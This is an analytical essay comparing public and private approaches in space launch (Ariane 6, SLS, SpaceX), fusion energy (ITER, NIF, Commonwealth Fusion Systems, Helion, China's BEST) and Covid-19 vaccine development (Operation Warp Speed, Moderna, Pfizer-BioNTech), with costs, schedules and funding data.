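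European governments agreed in 2014 to build Ariane 6, a cheaper successor to Ariane 5, but chose another expendable design. By the time it first flew in July 2024, SpaceX had been landing and reusing boosters for years. Ariane 5 had retired a year earlier, and before Ariane 6 flew, Europe bought Falcon 9 launches for some of its public satellites.

The consortium had reasons to avoid reuse that a private company would not have shared. The European Space Agency spreads contracts among its members roughly in proportion to what they pay, so each government has factories to protect. Alain Charmeau, who ran Ariane's manufacturer, said in 2018 that if Europe had ten launches a year and a rocket that could fly ten times, his teams would build one rocket a year. His objection was sensible for an employer with few, steady orders. SpaceX expected cheaper launches to bring more orders, and it later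 created many of them itself by launching its own Starlink internet satellites.

European governments subsidise Ariane because it still lets Europe reach space without another country's permission. It has not failed by that standard, but it no longer leads the launch market.

### The Space Launch System

NASA cancelled Constellation in 2010 because it was late and over budget. Congress then told the agency to build a new heavy rocket, using parts from Constellation and the Shuttle where practical. This rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), carries the Orion crew capsule and is the main rocket of Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. NASA gave the main contracts to Boeing, Northrop Grumman and Aerojet Rocketdyne without competition and on cost-plus terms. SLS first flew in late 2022, almost four years late.

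NASA's Office of Inspector General estimated in 2021 that each of the first four Artemis launches would cost $4.1 billion, including the Orion capsule and ground operations. Paul Martin, then the inspector general, told Congress that the cost was unsustainable. The upgraded rocket NASA was planning would alone account for at least $2.5 billion of a launch's cost.

SLS costs so much partly because each flight discards four RS-25 engines, a type that the Shuttle brought home and reused. The first four rockets use engines left over from the Shuttle, but after that, each new set of four will cost about $583 million. NASA paid SpaceX $178 million, less than a third as much, for the entire Falcon Heavy launch of its Europa Clipper probe. NASA says new engines will become 30% cheaper to make, but George Scott, from the inspector general's office, told Congress that this estimate leaves out $2.3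 billion in overhead and restart costs.

Using old designs for SLS was supposed to save time and money, but the engine and booster contracts ran about $6 billion over budget and six years late, according to Payload's *NASA Inspector General Highly Critical of SLS Spending*. The contractors had limited incentive to avoid this because their contracts were cost-plus and their fee depended on a NASA assessment in which cost control typically counted for only 25%.

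The second mobile launcher, a tower and platform for the upgraded SLS, had even worse problems. NASA hired the engineering company Bechtel to build it in June 2019 for $383 million, with delivery due in March 2023. According to NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026), NASA signed the contract before Boeing had settled the design of the upper stage that the tower would serve. Bechtel underestimated the work, and NASA had to cover the extra cost. By February 2026, when NASA ordered Bechtel to stop, the contract had grown to almost $1.6 billion. The auditors projected that finishing the tower would have brought the cost to $2 billion.

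NASA has tried to cut SLS costs by 50% by handing production to a joint venture of Boeing and Northrop Grumman. NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) called that goal "highly unrealistic". It concluded that the planned savings, such as a smaller workforce, would not reduce the cost much, and that the joint venture had found no customers outside NASA. Without rival bidders, NASA would also struggle to negotiate a lower price. Replacing Boeing would cost more than $4.5 billion and take ten years, in part because Boeing and its suppliers hold rights to some of the design data. NASA had tried something similar in 1996, when it gave Shuttle operations to a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin that had no rivals. The OIG estimates that the cost per launch rose by about 38%, to $1.45 billion.

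### Artemis in 2026

In February 2026, NASA dropped the upgraded SLS rocket from its Artemis program and decided to keep flying one standard version. It therefore no longer needed the second mobile launcher or a new Boeing upper stage, whose contract had grown from $962 million to almost $2 billion. NASA also gave up its plan to use Gateway, a small station in lunar orbit, as a staging post, and turned to building a base on the Moon's surface. NASA's Office of Inspector General found that contracts for four systems the agency now planned to cancel or repurpose, none of which had flown, had grown in value from nearly $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion.

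Two months later, Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon and back, the first people to make the trip since 1972. It was the second flight of SLS and the first with a crew.

A simpler version of SLS remains central to NASA's plans. The agency has added a test mission in Earth orbit, intends to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028 and wants a crewed landing every year after that. Flying the same rocket more often should reduce the cost of each flight, but NASA still has to buy it from the same contractors.

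### Where the commercial approach struggled

Artemis II is also the best argument for SLS. In 2023, NASA's auditors found that no other available rocket could send the 27-tonne Orion capsule to lunar orbit, though they expected commercial alternatives within three to five years. NASA could not have bought this service when it began work on SLS in 2011. It might have paid companies to develop a rocket, as it did for cargo, but a Moon rocket had far fewer potential customers and would have needed more private money.

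Fixed prices have not always produced a working vehicle either. In 2014, NASA promised Boeing $4.2 billion and SpaceX $2.6 billion to develop capsules and carry astronauts to the station. SpaceX began flying crews in 2020, at about $55 million a seat, compared with the $80 million Russia charged. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, first carried astronauts in June 2024, but it had trouble with its thrusters and NASA decided not to bring the two astronauts back in it. According to NASA OIG's *2025 Report on NASA's Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026), their ten-day mission became a stay of nine and a half months, and they came home on a SpaceX Dragon.

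Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on Starliner, so the contract protected taxpayers from most of the overrun. But NASA, which had hired two companies so that it would always have a backup, was left relying on SpaceX for American crew flights.

The private lunar landers show the same pattern. SpaceX and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin are building them at fixed prices, and NASA's bill has grown little, but both landers are late. By August 2025, SpaceX had flown its Starship ten times, losing the ship on the seventh, eighth and ninth flights, and had yet to demonstrate the refuelling in orbit that its lunar missions require. NASA now plans a landing in 2028, three years later than it planned in late 2023, although damage to Orion's heat shield caused some of that delay.

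NASA abandoned a fixed price for Gateway's living quarters. In 2021 it agreed on a fixed-price contract with Northrop Grumman, bringing the total value to $1.3 billion. Three years later it switched to cost-plus, saying that a fixed price was hard to administer on a development project. NASA had ordered the module before fully defining what it needed, and by its own analyses had less than a 1% chance of meeting the target date. The price reached $1.9 billion before NASA stopped the work. Cargo delivery was easier to buy at a fixed price because NASA could describe the job clearly without specifying the design.

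### What SpaceX got from NASA

SpaceX grew with NASA's support and was never a fully independent rival. After Falcon 1, it planned a rocket with five engines but chose nine instead because NASA needed to send more cargo. Musk said in 2012 that SpaceX could not have started or got so far without NASA. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, thought the company would have survived without the agency but would be "limping instead of running".

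NASA also shared knowledge that would have taken SpaceX years to acquire. Its Ames Research Center had invented the heat-shield material that SpaceX adapted for Dragon. The Shuttle carried SpaceX's docking sensor on two flights so the company could test it near the station. Mike Horkachuck, the NASA engineer assigned to SpaceX, said the company's staff had arrived with an "I know it all" attitude and took a while to accept help. NASA's cargo office had at most 14 civil servants, but they could call on experts from across the agency.

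Staff also moved to SpaceX from established contractors and NASA. The company had fewer than 100 employees when it won the cargo agreement in 2006 and about 3,000 by 2013. Among its early leaders, Tom Mueller, who led engine development, came from TRW, and Tim Buzza, who ran launches and tests, came from Boeing. When the Shuttle programme ended in 2011, thousands of experienced contractor staff lost their jobs just as SpaceX was expanding. Senior NASA officials joined later, including William Gerstenmaier, who had overseen human spaceflight, in 2020 and Kathryn Lueders, who had run the commercial crew programme, in 2023.

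Their reasons are harder to establish. Mueller had felt his ideas got lost in a large company. John Couluris, a SpaceX manager, told Hackler that the company trusted employees to do their jobs without excessive oversight. Randolph Brinkley, a former head of NASA's station programme, became president of Rocketplane Kistler partly because he worried that the station would be of little use to science without reliable cargo flights. Share options presumably mattered too. These few accounts, mostly from senior staff, don't show whether freedom, purpose or money mattered most to the thousands of others.

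SpaceX has also lost people, including Couluris, who later moved to Blue Origin, where he has led its lunar lander work. The older contractors lost some skilled staff too. NASA's auditors attributed welding errors on SLS fuel tanks partly to the departure of experienced workers and mistakes by new ones, though they did not say where the experienced workers had gone.

### How much reuse, launch rate and customers explain

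SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and first reused one in March 2017. Reuse therefore cannot explain why Falcon 9 was so cheap to develop or how it first won customers from Ariane. Reuse does not guarantee low costs either, since the Shuttle was largely reusable and still cost more than a billion dollars a flight.

Launch rate made a much larger difference to the Shuttle, since NASA had to pay for its workforce and facilities however often it flew. Zapata compared what NASA paid to deliver a kilogram of cargo to the station, using flights up to June 2017 and 2017 dollars:

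| Vehicle | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|
| SpaceX Dragon | $89,000 |
| Orbital Cygnus | $135,000 |
| Shuttle, two flights a year (hypothetical) | $272,000 |
| Shuttle, five flights a year (hypothetical) | $96,000 |

At five flights a year with its usual load, the Shuttle would have been cheaper than Cygnus and nearly as cheap as Dragon, and it would also have carried astronauts. But the station needed far less cargo than that, and NASA would have had to pay for all five flights. The commercial companies could sell NASA a smaller amount at a reasonable price.

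Cygnus helps to separate the other causes. Orbital did not reuse its Antares rocket, which had almost no customers besides NASA, yet Cygnus cost half as much per kilogram as the Shuttle at two flights a year. A simpler vehicle, bought at a fixed price in the quantity NASA needed, was enough for that saving. Dragon cost a third less per kilogram than Cygnus. This was probably due in part to SpaceX's outside customers, who helped to pay for its factory and staff, but SpaceX may also have saved money by making its own parts.

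Reuse and launch rate became more important after 2017, and each made the other more valuable. SpaceX launched more than 130 Falcon rockets in 2024, most of them carrying Starlink satellites. A company that flies this often can spread the cost of developing and maintaining reusable boosters over far more launches than one that flies once a year.

The same factors explain only part of SLS's cost. If NASA could reuse the engines for free, a $2.5 billion rocket would still cost about $1.9 billion. One independent study estimated that building a second SLS each year would cut the cost by a third. Both savings together would lower the cost to around $1.3 billion, still seven times what NASA paid for its Falcon Heavy launch. SLS can, however, send much heavier loads to the Moon. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the large workforce, the inherited design and contracts that no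 other company could bid for.

A second launch each year would also need a second customer. Boeing has looked for one, but the US Air Force and Space Force declined because cheaper rockets already met their needs. Even NASA's Europa Clipper, which Congress had assigned to SLS, launched on a SpaceX rocket.

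## Fusion: ITER, national laboratories and private companies

Fusion is less mature than rocketry was when SpaceX entered the launch business. Nobody has yet sold electricity from fusion, so public and private projects are still competing over experiments. Public laboratories hold almost all the scientific records, but the largest public project, ITER, is so far behind schedule that a company or the Chinese state may reach one of its main goals first.

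### What a fusion machine has to do

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, which releases energy. Most projects use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Because nuclei repel each other, the fuel has to be at about 100 million degrees Celsius or more. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. It also has to be dense enough, and hold its heat long enough, for many nuclei to collide. Physicists commonly measure progress by the "triple product", which is the fuel's temperature multiplied by its density and by how long it holds its heat.

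ITER and many of its rivals are tokamaks, ring-shaped chambers in which magnets keep the plasma off the walls. Another approach uses lasers to crush a tiny capsule of fuel so quickly that the fuel fuses before it can fly apart.

The gain, Q, is the fusion energy produced divided by the heating energy put into the fuel. ITER's designers aim for 500 megawatts (MW) of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, a Q of 10.

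A Q above 1 is not enough for a power station. Suppose a plant heated its plasma with 50 MW, using systems that were 40% efficient and so drew 125 MW of electricity, and turned 40% of its total heat into electricity. At a Q of 10, it would produce 550 MW of heat and 220 MW of electricity, leaving 95 MW to run its pumps and refrigerators and supply customers. At a Q of 1.5, it would produce 50 MW of electricity, less than half of what the heating systems would draw.

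### Who holds the records

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser facility at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is the only machine to have passed a Q of 1. On 5 December 2022, its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) to a target and fusion released 3.15 MJ, a Q of about 1.5. In April 2025, a shot that delivered 2.08 MJ released 8.6 MJ, a Q of about 4.1. However, the lasers draw around 300 MJ from the grid for each shot, about 35 times what fusion released in the 2025 shot.

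NIF survived a delay that few private investors would have accepted, because the US government built it mainly for nuclear weapons research. It opened in 2009, missed its target of ignition by 2012 and took another ten years to achieve it.

| Record | Machine | Run by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Q | NIF | US national laboratory | About 4.1 (2025) |
| Most fusion energy from one pulse of a magnetic machine | JET | European and British public bodies | 69 MJ (2023) |
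| Longest tokamak plasma | WEST | French state agency | 1,337 seconds (2025) |
| Highest triple product in a magnetic machine | JT-60U | Japanese state institute | 1990s |
| Hottest plasma in a private machine | Polaris | Helion | 150 million °C (2026) |

Private companies' highest plasma temperature is well short of the more than 500 million degrees that the publicly funded JT-60U tokamak reached in 1996. The record for sustaining a plasma is broken more often. China's EAST tokamak sustained one for 1,066 seconds in January 2025, and WEST beat that a month later.

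JET and JT-60U have closed. JET's closure in 2023 left Europe without a tokamak that can use tritium, and ITER will not run at full power with tritium until 2039.

### How ITER's members share the work

ITER is a tokamak under construction in southern France. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU pays for nearly half, and each of the others contributes about 9%.

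ITER's members mostly contribute parts rather than money. Each has its own agency, which hires manufacturers at home and ships the finished pieces to France. This gives every member's industry experience building fusion equipment, which is a large part of why governments joined. But it also means the central ITER Organization has to fit together parts from suppliers it did not choose.

ITER's vacuum vessel, the steel chamber around the plasma, consists of nine sectors, of which Europe supplied five and South Korea four. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) names three companies that worked with the EU's agency, Fusion for Energy, on the European sectors. If one sector is slightly the wrong shape, the neighbouring sectors may not fit, including any that another government paid for.

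The members also have to agree on major decisions. They spent years arguing over whether to build in France or Japan, and settled on France in 2005 only after Europe promised Japan extra contracts and staff posts. Members are hard to remove, too. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia still has a role in the project despite EU sanctions.

### Why ITER is late

When the members signed the ITER agreement in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016. By 2016 they had postponed it to 2025. In 2024 the project dropped that date and instead planned to start research in 2034.

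The pandemic cannot explain the first nine years of delay. The members had started with an unfinished design, and each member's agency had its own budget, contractors and priorities. An outside review in 2013 criticised the management and urged the central organisation and the agencies to work as one project. Two years later, the members changed the consortium's structure to address these problems, giving a new director-general more power over technical decisions and a reserve fund to pay for design changes.

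The second nine-year delay had more causes. Covid-19 closed factories and slowed deliveries. Engineers also found that the edges of some vessel sectors were too misshapen to weld as planned, and that corrosion had cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shield, which protects the very cold magnets from heat. In early 2022, France's nuclear regulator withheld permission to start welding the vessel. The project later lifted out an installed module for repairs.

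Any first-of-a-kind machine might have had these faults, but the consortium's structure probably made them more expensive. No single customer supervised all the factories, and a repair to one member's part delayed work on everyone else's.

The jump from 2025 to 2034 also overstates the recent delay. The first plasma planned for 2025 would have been a brief test of an incomplete machine, whereas research in 2034 should begin with a much more complete one. Full-power operation with deuterium and tritium, which matters more, slipped four years, from 2035 to 2039.

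JET, a joint European project, suggests that a consortium need not be this slow. Its members also argued for about two years over where to put it, but a central team bought most of the parts from a common budget, and JET started up in 1983 after about five years of construction. However, it was a much smaller and simpler machine.

ITER's assembly has gone better since the repairs. Workers installed the sixth of nine modules in July 2026, almost six months ahead of the current schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They lowered in the seventh on 25 and 26 November, and the last two should be in place by the middle of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). In Xinhua's *La Chine s'impose comme l'un des leaders mondiaux de la fusion* (2026), Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy head, gives some of the credit to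 a Chinese contractor that worked faster and at lower cost than the project had hoped.

### How stronger magnets allow a smaller machine

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a company near Boston, is building a tokamak called SPARC. It is far smaller than ITER but should reach a similar Q because its magnets are stronger.

A stronger magnetic field can hold a plasma at higher pressure, where nuclei collide more often. If the plasma's pressure rises in proportion to the magnetic field's pressure, the fusion power from each cubic metre grows with the fourth power of the field. SPARC's field at the centre of the plasma can reach 12.2 tesla, against 5.3 tesla for ITER, which in principle allows about 28 times as much power per cubic metre. SPARC's designers use only part of that advantage and keep the rest as a safety margin. SPARC's plasma ring has a radius of 1.85 metres, compared with 6.2 metres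 for ITER's.

ITER could not easily have done the same. Its members chose their magnets before manufacturers could make enough of the newer superconducting tape, which stays superconducting in much stronger magnetic fields. Once the seven members had ordered parts to fit one design, switching would have meant starting again. US ITER's leaflet *ITER and the Fusion Ecosystem* presents the older magnets as a deliberate choice of well-understood technology. That choice was sensible in 2006, but ITER's schedule is so long that others have had time to build with better magnets.

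CFS took its approach from publicly funded research. The US Department of Energy paid for a series of compact, high-field tokamaks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The last of them, Alcator C-Mod, set a record for plasma pressure on its final day of operation, 30 September 2016. *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Graziano, 2026) describes that run as a step towards the company's own machine. The department closed C-Mod partly because America's contribution to ITER was taking up more of its fusion budget. MIT researchers who wanted to build a successor then had to look for private money, and in 2018 they founded CFS, one of ITER's main rivals.

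In September 2021, CFS and MIT tested a large magnet that reached 20 tesla. Bob Mumgaard, who runs CFS, told Congress that this result helped the company raise $1.8 billion (*Written Testimony of Dr. Bob Mumgaard*, 2025). Investors therefore paid for most of SPARC only after CFS had dealt with its largest technical risk.

### What CFS and Helion have achieved so far

SPARC has not yet made a plasma. Mumgaard described it as over 70% complete in September 2025, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems' undated post *CFS begins preparing a home for our 100 million degree fusion plasma* says nearly 75%. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, reports that by August 2026 CFS had tested 13 of the 18 main magnets and expected to start the machine "in coming months". CFS has been aiming for a Q above 1 in 2027, two years later than it planned when it raised the $1.8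 billion.

CFS has some basis for its confidence. SPARC is a conventional tokamak apart from its magnets, and CFS designed it for a Q above 10, so it could perform much worse than expected and still exceed a Q of 1. The magnets work on a test stand, but the company has yet to show that the whole machine works.

Helion, a company in Washington State, has a riskier design. Its machines fire two rings of plasma into each other and squeeze them with magnets in short pulses. As the hot plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field, which drives a current in the coils. Helion hopes to generate electricity this way, without boiling water to drive a turbine.

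Helion (2026) announced in February that its seventh prototype, Polaris, had achieved measurable deuterium-tritium fusion and a temperature of 150 million degrees, both firsts for a private company. It did not report a Q or any electricity generation. Helion once expected Polaris to produce more electricity than it consumed as early as 2024. The company now promises only to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which Polaris could do while consuming far more electricity than it produces.

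Helion has also become more cautious about Orion, the power station it is building to supply Microsoft. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the company has removed a promise of electricity by 2028 from its website and now mentions only "initial operations" that year. In November, *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (Heatmap News, 2026) gave the end of 2030 as the new date for Orion's full 50 MW.

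Two physicists have questioned whether Helion's design can work. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris would probably not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Helion's plan also requires the fuel nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons around them, and Karl Lackner argued that they would not. Helion answers that it can recover energy more efficiently than older estimates assume, and before the nuclei cool. Publishing Polaris's energy balance could settle much of this argument, but Helion shares less about its research than CFS does.

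Investors have tolerated these delays, so they are evidently not always impatient, at least while they have plenty of money. Helion raised another $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion in June 2026, when its target for net electricity was already well overdue. CFS raised another $1 billion a month later (Proctor, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*).

### China's BEST

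China is a member of ITER but is also building its own tokamak, BEST, in Hefei. NEO Fusion, a state-backed company with €1.85 billion of capital, is in charge of the project. Like SPARC, BEST is a compact machine with a strong magnetic field.

Mumgaard told Congress that SPARC and China's BEST were both aiming for a Q above 1 in 2027. He was asking for money, which gave him a reason to make BEST sound close. A later study, Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends*, puts BEST's first plasma in late 2027 or early 2028 and a Q of 1 at around 2030. Even on that schedule, BEST would be years ahead of ITER.

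In July 2026, a magnet coil made of the newer superconductor for a "compact" Chinese fusion device, probably BEST, passed its tests at a state institute, according to *China completes world's largest fusion magnet, clearing key hurdle for 'artificial sun'* (Li and Tao, 2026).

BEST is evidence against blaming ITER's slowness on public money. The Chinese state can choose a design, pick the suppliers and pay them without asking ITER's six other members. China has also learned from ITER. Bécoulet said that China began with very small laboratories and little know-how, and it now makes superconducting cables and magnets for ITER.

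### Who pays for fusion

In a study published in July 2026, Fusion for Energy found that fusion received about €20.35 billion in funding across five economies from 2022 to 2025, about 78% of it public.

| | Public, € billion | Private, € billion | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.97 | 2.41 | 67% |
| China | 5.45 | 1.50 | 78% |
| European Union | 2.99 | 0.34 | 90% |
| Japan and Britain together | 2.48 | 0.21 | 92% |

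The totals include money that governments have formally committed but not yet spent. The public column also includes the value of parts for ITER (€2.12 billion of it from the EU) and €3.73 billion that China put into state-controlled companies such as NEO Fusion.

The overall public share depends most on how the study classifies those Chinese companies. Counting that €3.73 billion as private would lower the share to about 60%, while leaving out the European and Chinese parts for ITER would lower it only to about 75%. The classification also explains why Mumgaard could say that Chinese fusion companies had attracted more investment than American ones for three years running, while Fusion for Energy shows America well ahead in private capital.

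The choice of years also matters, because CFS announced its $1.8 billion round in December 2021, just before the period begins, and raised its latest $1 billion after it ended. Fusion for Energy manages Europe's share of ITER, so it has an interest in showing that public money matters. Still, no reasonable adjustment would make private money the larger part of the total.

The companies want more public money. Mumgaard said CFS and its peers were at "the absolute edge" of what venture capital could fund. He asked for about $2 billion for an existing programme that pays companies when they reach milestones, as NASA paid SpaceX, and up to $3 billion more to help build the first power stations. He also asked the government to build test facilities for materials and fuel that no single company could afford. Helion wants Congress to extend a tax credit for clean manufacturing.

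### Where the scientists go

CFS quadrupled its staff between 2021 and 2025, to more than 1,000 people. Mumgaard said this made it the largest US organisation devoted to fusion. Many of its early leaders, including Mumgaard, came from MIT's publicly funded laboratory. Helion's approach also came from public research, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later on a machine at the University of Washington that the Department of Energy paid for.

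NIF's success had a similar effect. Debra Callahan, who had worked on NIF's targets, left for the start-up Focused Energy around the time of the 2022 shot. Annie Kritcher, who led the design of that experiment, later co-founded the laser-fusion company Inertia while keeping a post at Livermore. Eric Lander, who ran one of the public genome consortium's largest sequencing centres, now leads Pacific Fusion, whose investors release their money as the company reaches milestones.

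These are well-known people, so their moves are weak evidence of how many ordinary engineers have left public laboratories or what they earn. But after the government closed C-Mod, a company offered the researchers there a new machine, which suggests that researchers care about having one to work on.

CFS pays for work at 13 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, so some public scientists help the company without leaving their jobs. Mumgaard complained that agreeing on a contract could take a year or more.

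### Have private companies overtaken ITER?

Neither ITER nor any private company has reached a Q of 1, so neither side is ahead on results. CFS's schedule, however, is well ahead of ITER's. Even if CFS's SPARC tokamak reached a Q of 1 five years late, in 2032, it would do so before ITER began research.

SPARC would not, however, do everything that ITER should do.

| | ITER | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
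| Planned Q | 10 | Above 10 |
| Planned fusion power | 500 MW | About 140 MW |
| Length of a full-power pulse | About 400 seconds | About 10 seconds |
| Main target date | 2039, full power | 2027, Q above 1 |

One full ITER pulse would release about 140 times as much fusion energy as one from SPARC. A power station has to run for much longer than SPARC's ten-second pulses, and its walls have to survive the heat and radiation. Researchers should learn more about long, self-heated plasmas from ITER than from SPARC, though ITER will not run like a power station either.

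ITER's supporters also argue that companies depend on it. US ITER says that American fusion companies already receive information and know-how from the project, and that ITER was never meant as a model for a pilot power plant. Fusion for Energy says it has had more than 2,700 European companies and laboratories as contractors since 2007. Many of them had to learn how to make large magnets, vessels and remote-handling equipment, and they can now sell those skills to private firms. Young engineers have also trained on the project. CFS predicted SPARC's performance partly with a formula that scientists preparing for ITER derived from experiments on public tokamaks around the world.

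The case for suppliers and training is strong because companies can use both today. The value of ITER's future data depends on how far behind schedule the companies fall. CFS wants to start building its first power station, ARC, in 2028 and deliver electricity in the early 2030s. On that schedule, it would have designed, built and run ARC before ITER reaches full power in 2039, but if ARC slips by a decade, its engineers may find ITER's results useful.

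## Covid-19 vaccines: the state as researcher, buyer and competitor

The developers of Covid-19 vaccines had decisive results in less than a year, while fusion laboratories and companies are still waiting for theirs. Governments had funded much of the underlying research. Once the pandemic began, the United States mostly paid companies to develop and make vaccines, while Russia and China relied heavily on state-owned developers. Many poorer countries depended on COVAX, an international consortium that had to compete with rich governments for doses.

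### How Operation Warp Speed worked

A company normally develops a vaccine one step at a time. It tests the vaccine on animals, then on fewer than 100 healthy people (phase 1), then on up to a few hundred (phase 2) and finally on thousands (phase 3). It starts large-scale production only near the end. Because it can stop after any step, it loses less money if the vaccine fails, but the process usually takes years.

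Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced on 15 May 2020, took on much of the financial risk of doing these steps at the same time. Its goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Its chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, had run vaccine research at the drug company GSK. By March 2021 the government had committed at least $20 billion, most of it to six developers.

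Officials began by choosing several vaccines that worked in different ways. Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy* quotes Slaoui's original plan, which was to back eight vaccines, two on each of four technologies. The programme ended up with six on three technologies. All six taught the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter human cells:

- Moderna and the partnership of Pfizer and BioNTech used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making the protein.
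- AstraZeneca and Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, put the instructions inside a harmless virus.
- Novavax and the partnership of Sanofi and GSK made the protein itself and added an ingredient to strengthen the immune response.

Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), considered only the ready-made protein a proven technology. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) also reports that the companies overlapped their trials. One company said it spent three weeks reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, a step that might normally take six months. Every company that had started phase 3 by January 2021 did so before finishing phase 1. None skipped the small human safety trials, but at least half began them before completing certain animal studies, relying partly on data from earlier vaccines of the same type.

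Meanwhile, companies made doses in bulk before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Money alone could not make this happen quickly, because factories, materials and skilled staff were scarce. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually shipped within a week. To help all six developers, the government used the Defense Production Act, which lets it move chosen contracts to the front of a supplier's queue. It also had Army engineers oversee plant expansions, sped up visas for foreign technicians and asked for 16 defence staff to do quality control at two plants. Private investors could not have offered most of this help.

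The government ordered doses in advance, starting with 100 million from each developer. Under five of the six contracts, it paid for progress before a vaccine was authorised.

Warp Speed was more successful at getting vaccines authorised than at getting them made. Slaoui had predicted "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020, which BioCentury judged about ten times too high. Companies had released only 63.7 million by the end of January 2021, though the total reached 226 million two months later.

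### Why six vaccines were safer than one

If each of the six vaccines has a 40% chance of working and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all six fail is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 95%.

However, vaccines that use the same technology tend to fail together. Suppose each technology has a 50% chance of suiting this virus. If it does, each vaccine based on it has an 80% chance of working, and if it doesn't, they all fail. Each vaccine still has a 40% chance of working overall, but it now matters which six the government chooses.

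| What the government backs | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| One vaccine | 40% |
| Six vaccines on one technology | 50% |
| Six vaccines, two on each of three technologies | 86% |
| Six vaccines with fully independent chances | 95% |

Adding five more vaccines helps very little if they all use one technology, because the technology itself may fail, and much more if they are spread over three. The chances of success of Warp Speed's six vaccines were probably less independent than the 86% example assumes, because all six targeted the spike protein and would have failed together if that had been the wrong target.

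Four of the six eventually won US authorisation. AstraZeneca and Sanofi did not, despite first production contracts worth $1.2 billion and $1.8 billion. The contracts were still reasonable insurance, because nobody knew in the summer of 2020 which vaccines would fail, and each extra month of the pandemic cost far more than they did.

### Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech

Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Within two days, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had settled on the design of a vaccine. They moved this quickly because NIH scientists had spent years working out how to hold proteins like the virus's spike in the shape they have before fusing with a cell, which produces a better immune response. The NIH also ran the first trial, which gave its first injection on 16 March, 65 days after the sequence was published.

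BioNTech, a German company, had also begun work in January, and it brought in Pfizer, one of the world's largest drug companies, in March. Their first volunteer received an injection on 23 April, more than five weeks after Moderna's. Both vaccines entered phase 3 on 27 July. Moderna slowed its recruitment in September to enrol more volunteers from ethnic minorities, and Pfizer and BioNTech finished first. Britain authorised their vaccine on 2 December and the United States on 11 December, a week before it authorised Moderna's.

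The two companies had very different arrangements with the US government. GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) sets out the terms:

| | Moderna | Pfizer and BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
| First US award for development | $430 million, April 2020 | None |
| First order | 100 million doses, August 2020 | 100 million doses, July 2020 |
| Price per dose | $12.25, plus $3 if authorised by 31 January 2021 | $19.50 |
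| When the state paid | As Moderna reached milestones | After authorisation, on delivery |

Even with the $3 bonus Moderna earned, its first 100 million doses cost $425 million less than Pfizer's, almost exactly what the government had first given Moderna for development. But the government went on to spend about $1.8 billion on Moderna's trials. Including that support, Moderna's first doses cost more than Pfizer's.

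Pfizer could accept a contract that paid nothing if its vaccine failed because it had about $42 billion in revenue in 2020. Moderna had never sold a product and could hardly have run a 30,000-person trial on the same terms. Public development money therefore mattered more to Moderna, and it gave the United States a second mRNA vaccine in case Pfizer's failed.

Pfizer's independence also meant that government officials could not place staff in its factories, as they could with the other five developers, and had less warning of production problems. The Pfizer vaccine did receive public development money from the German government, which awarded BioNTech $445 million to speed up development and expand production.

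### What US taxpayers paid for

Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, made the most careful estimate of American public spending on these two vaccines. They identified four essential inventions: the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells, the chemical changes that stop the body from attacking it, the stabilised spike protein, and the methods for turning mRNA into a vaccine. From 121 patents and published histories, they listed 205 scientists, then searched for their papers and the NIH grants that funded that research.

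This produced 2,676 grants. Each got one point if a listed scientist led the work and another if its title or summary mentioned one of the inventions or Covid-19. The researchers read the summaries of the grants with two points and counted 34 as directly related. They then added spending by the Defense Department and by the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the health agency that funds medicines for emergencies.

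| US public spending, in 2022 dollars | Amount |
|---|---|
| Research and development, 1985 to 2019 | $337 million |
| Clinical trials, 2020 to March 2022 | $2.2 billion |
| Manufacturing and basic research, 2020 to March 2022 | $108 million |
| Buying doses, 2020 to March 2022 | $29.2 billion |
| Total | $31.9 billion |

The total overstates the state's investment, because 92% of it, or $29.2 billion, bought doses. About half of the two billion doses were for donation to other countries. Most people would not call buying a finished product at the market price an investment in research. But the early orders carried some risk and encouraged companies to build capacity, so part of the $29.2 billion counts as such an investment.

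The $337 million, by contrast, is probably too low. Lalani and colleagues left out 603 indirectly related grants, worth $5.9 billion, and spending by other governments. Canada paid for much of the work on the fatty particles, and Germany had supported BioNTech's founders since the late 1990s. Another study put the NIH's spending on mRNA vaccines before 2020 at $943 million.

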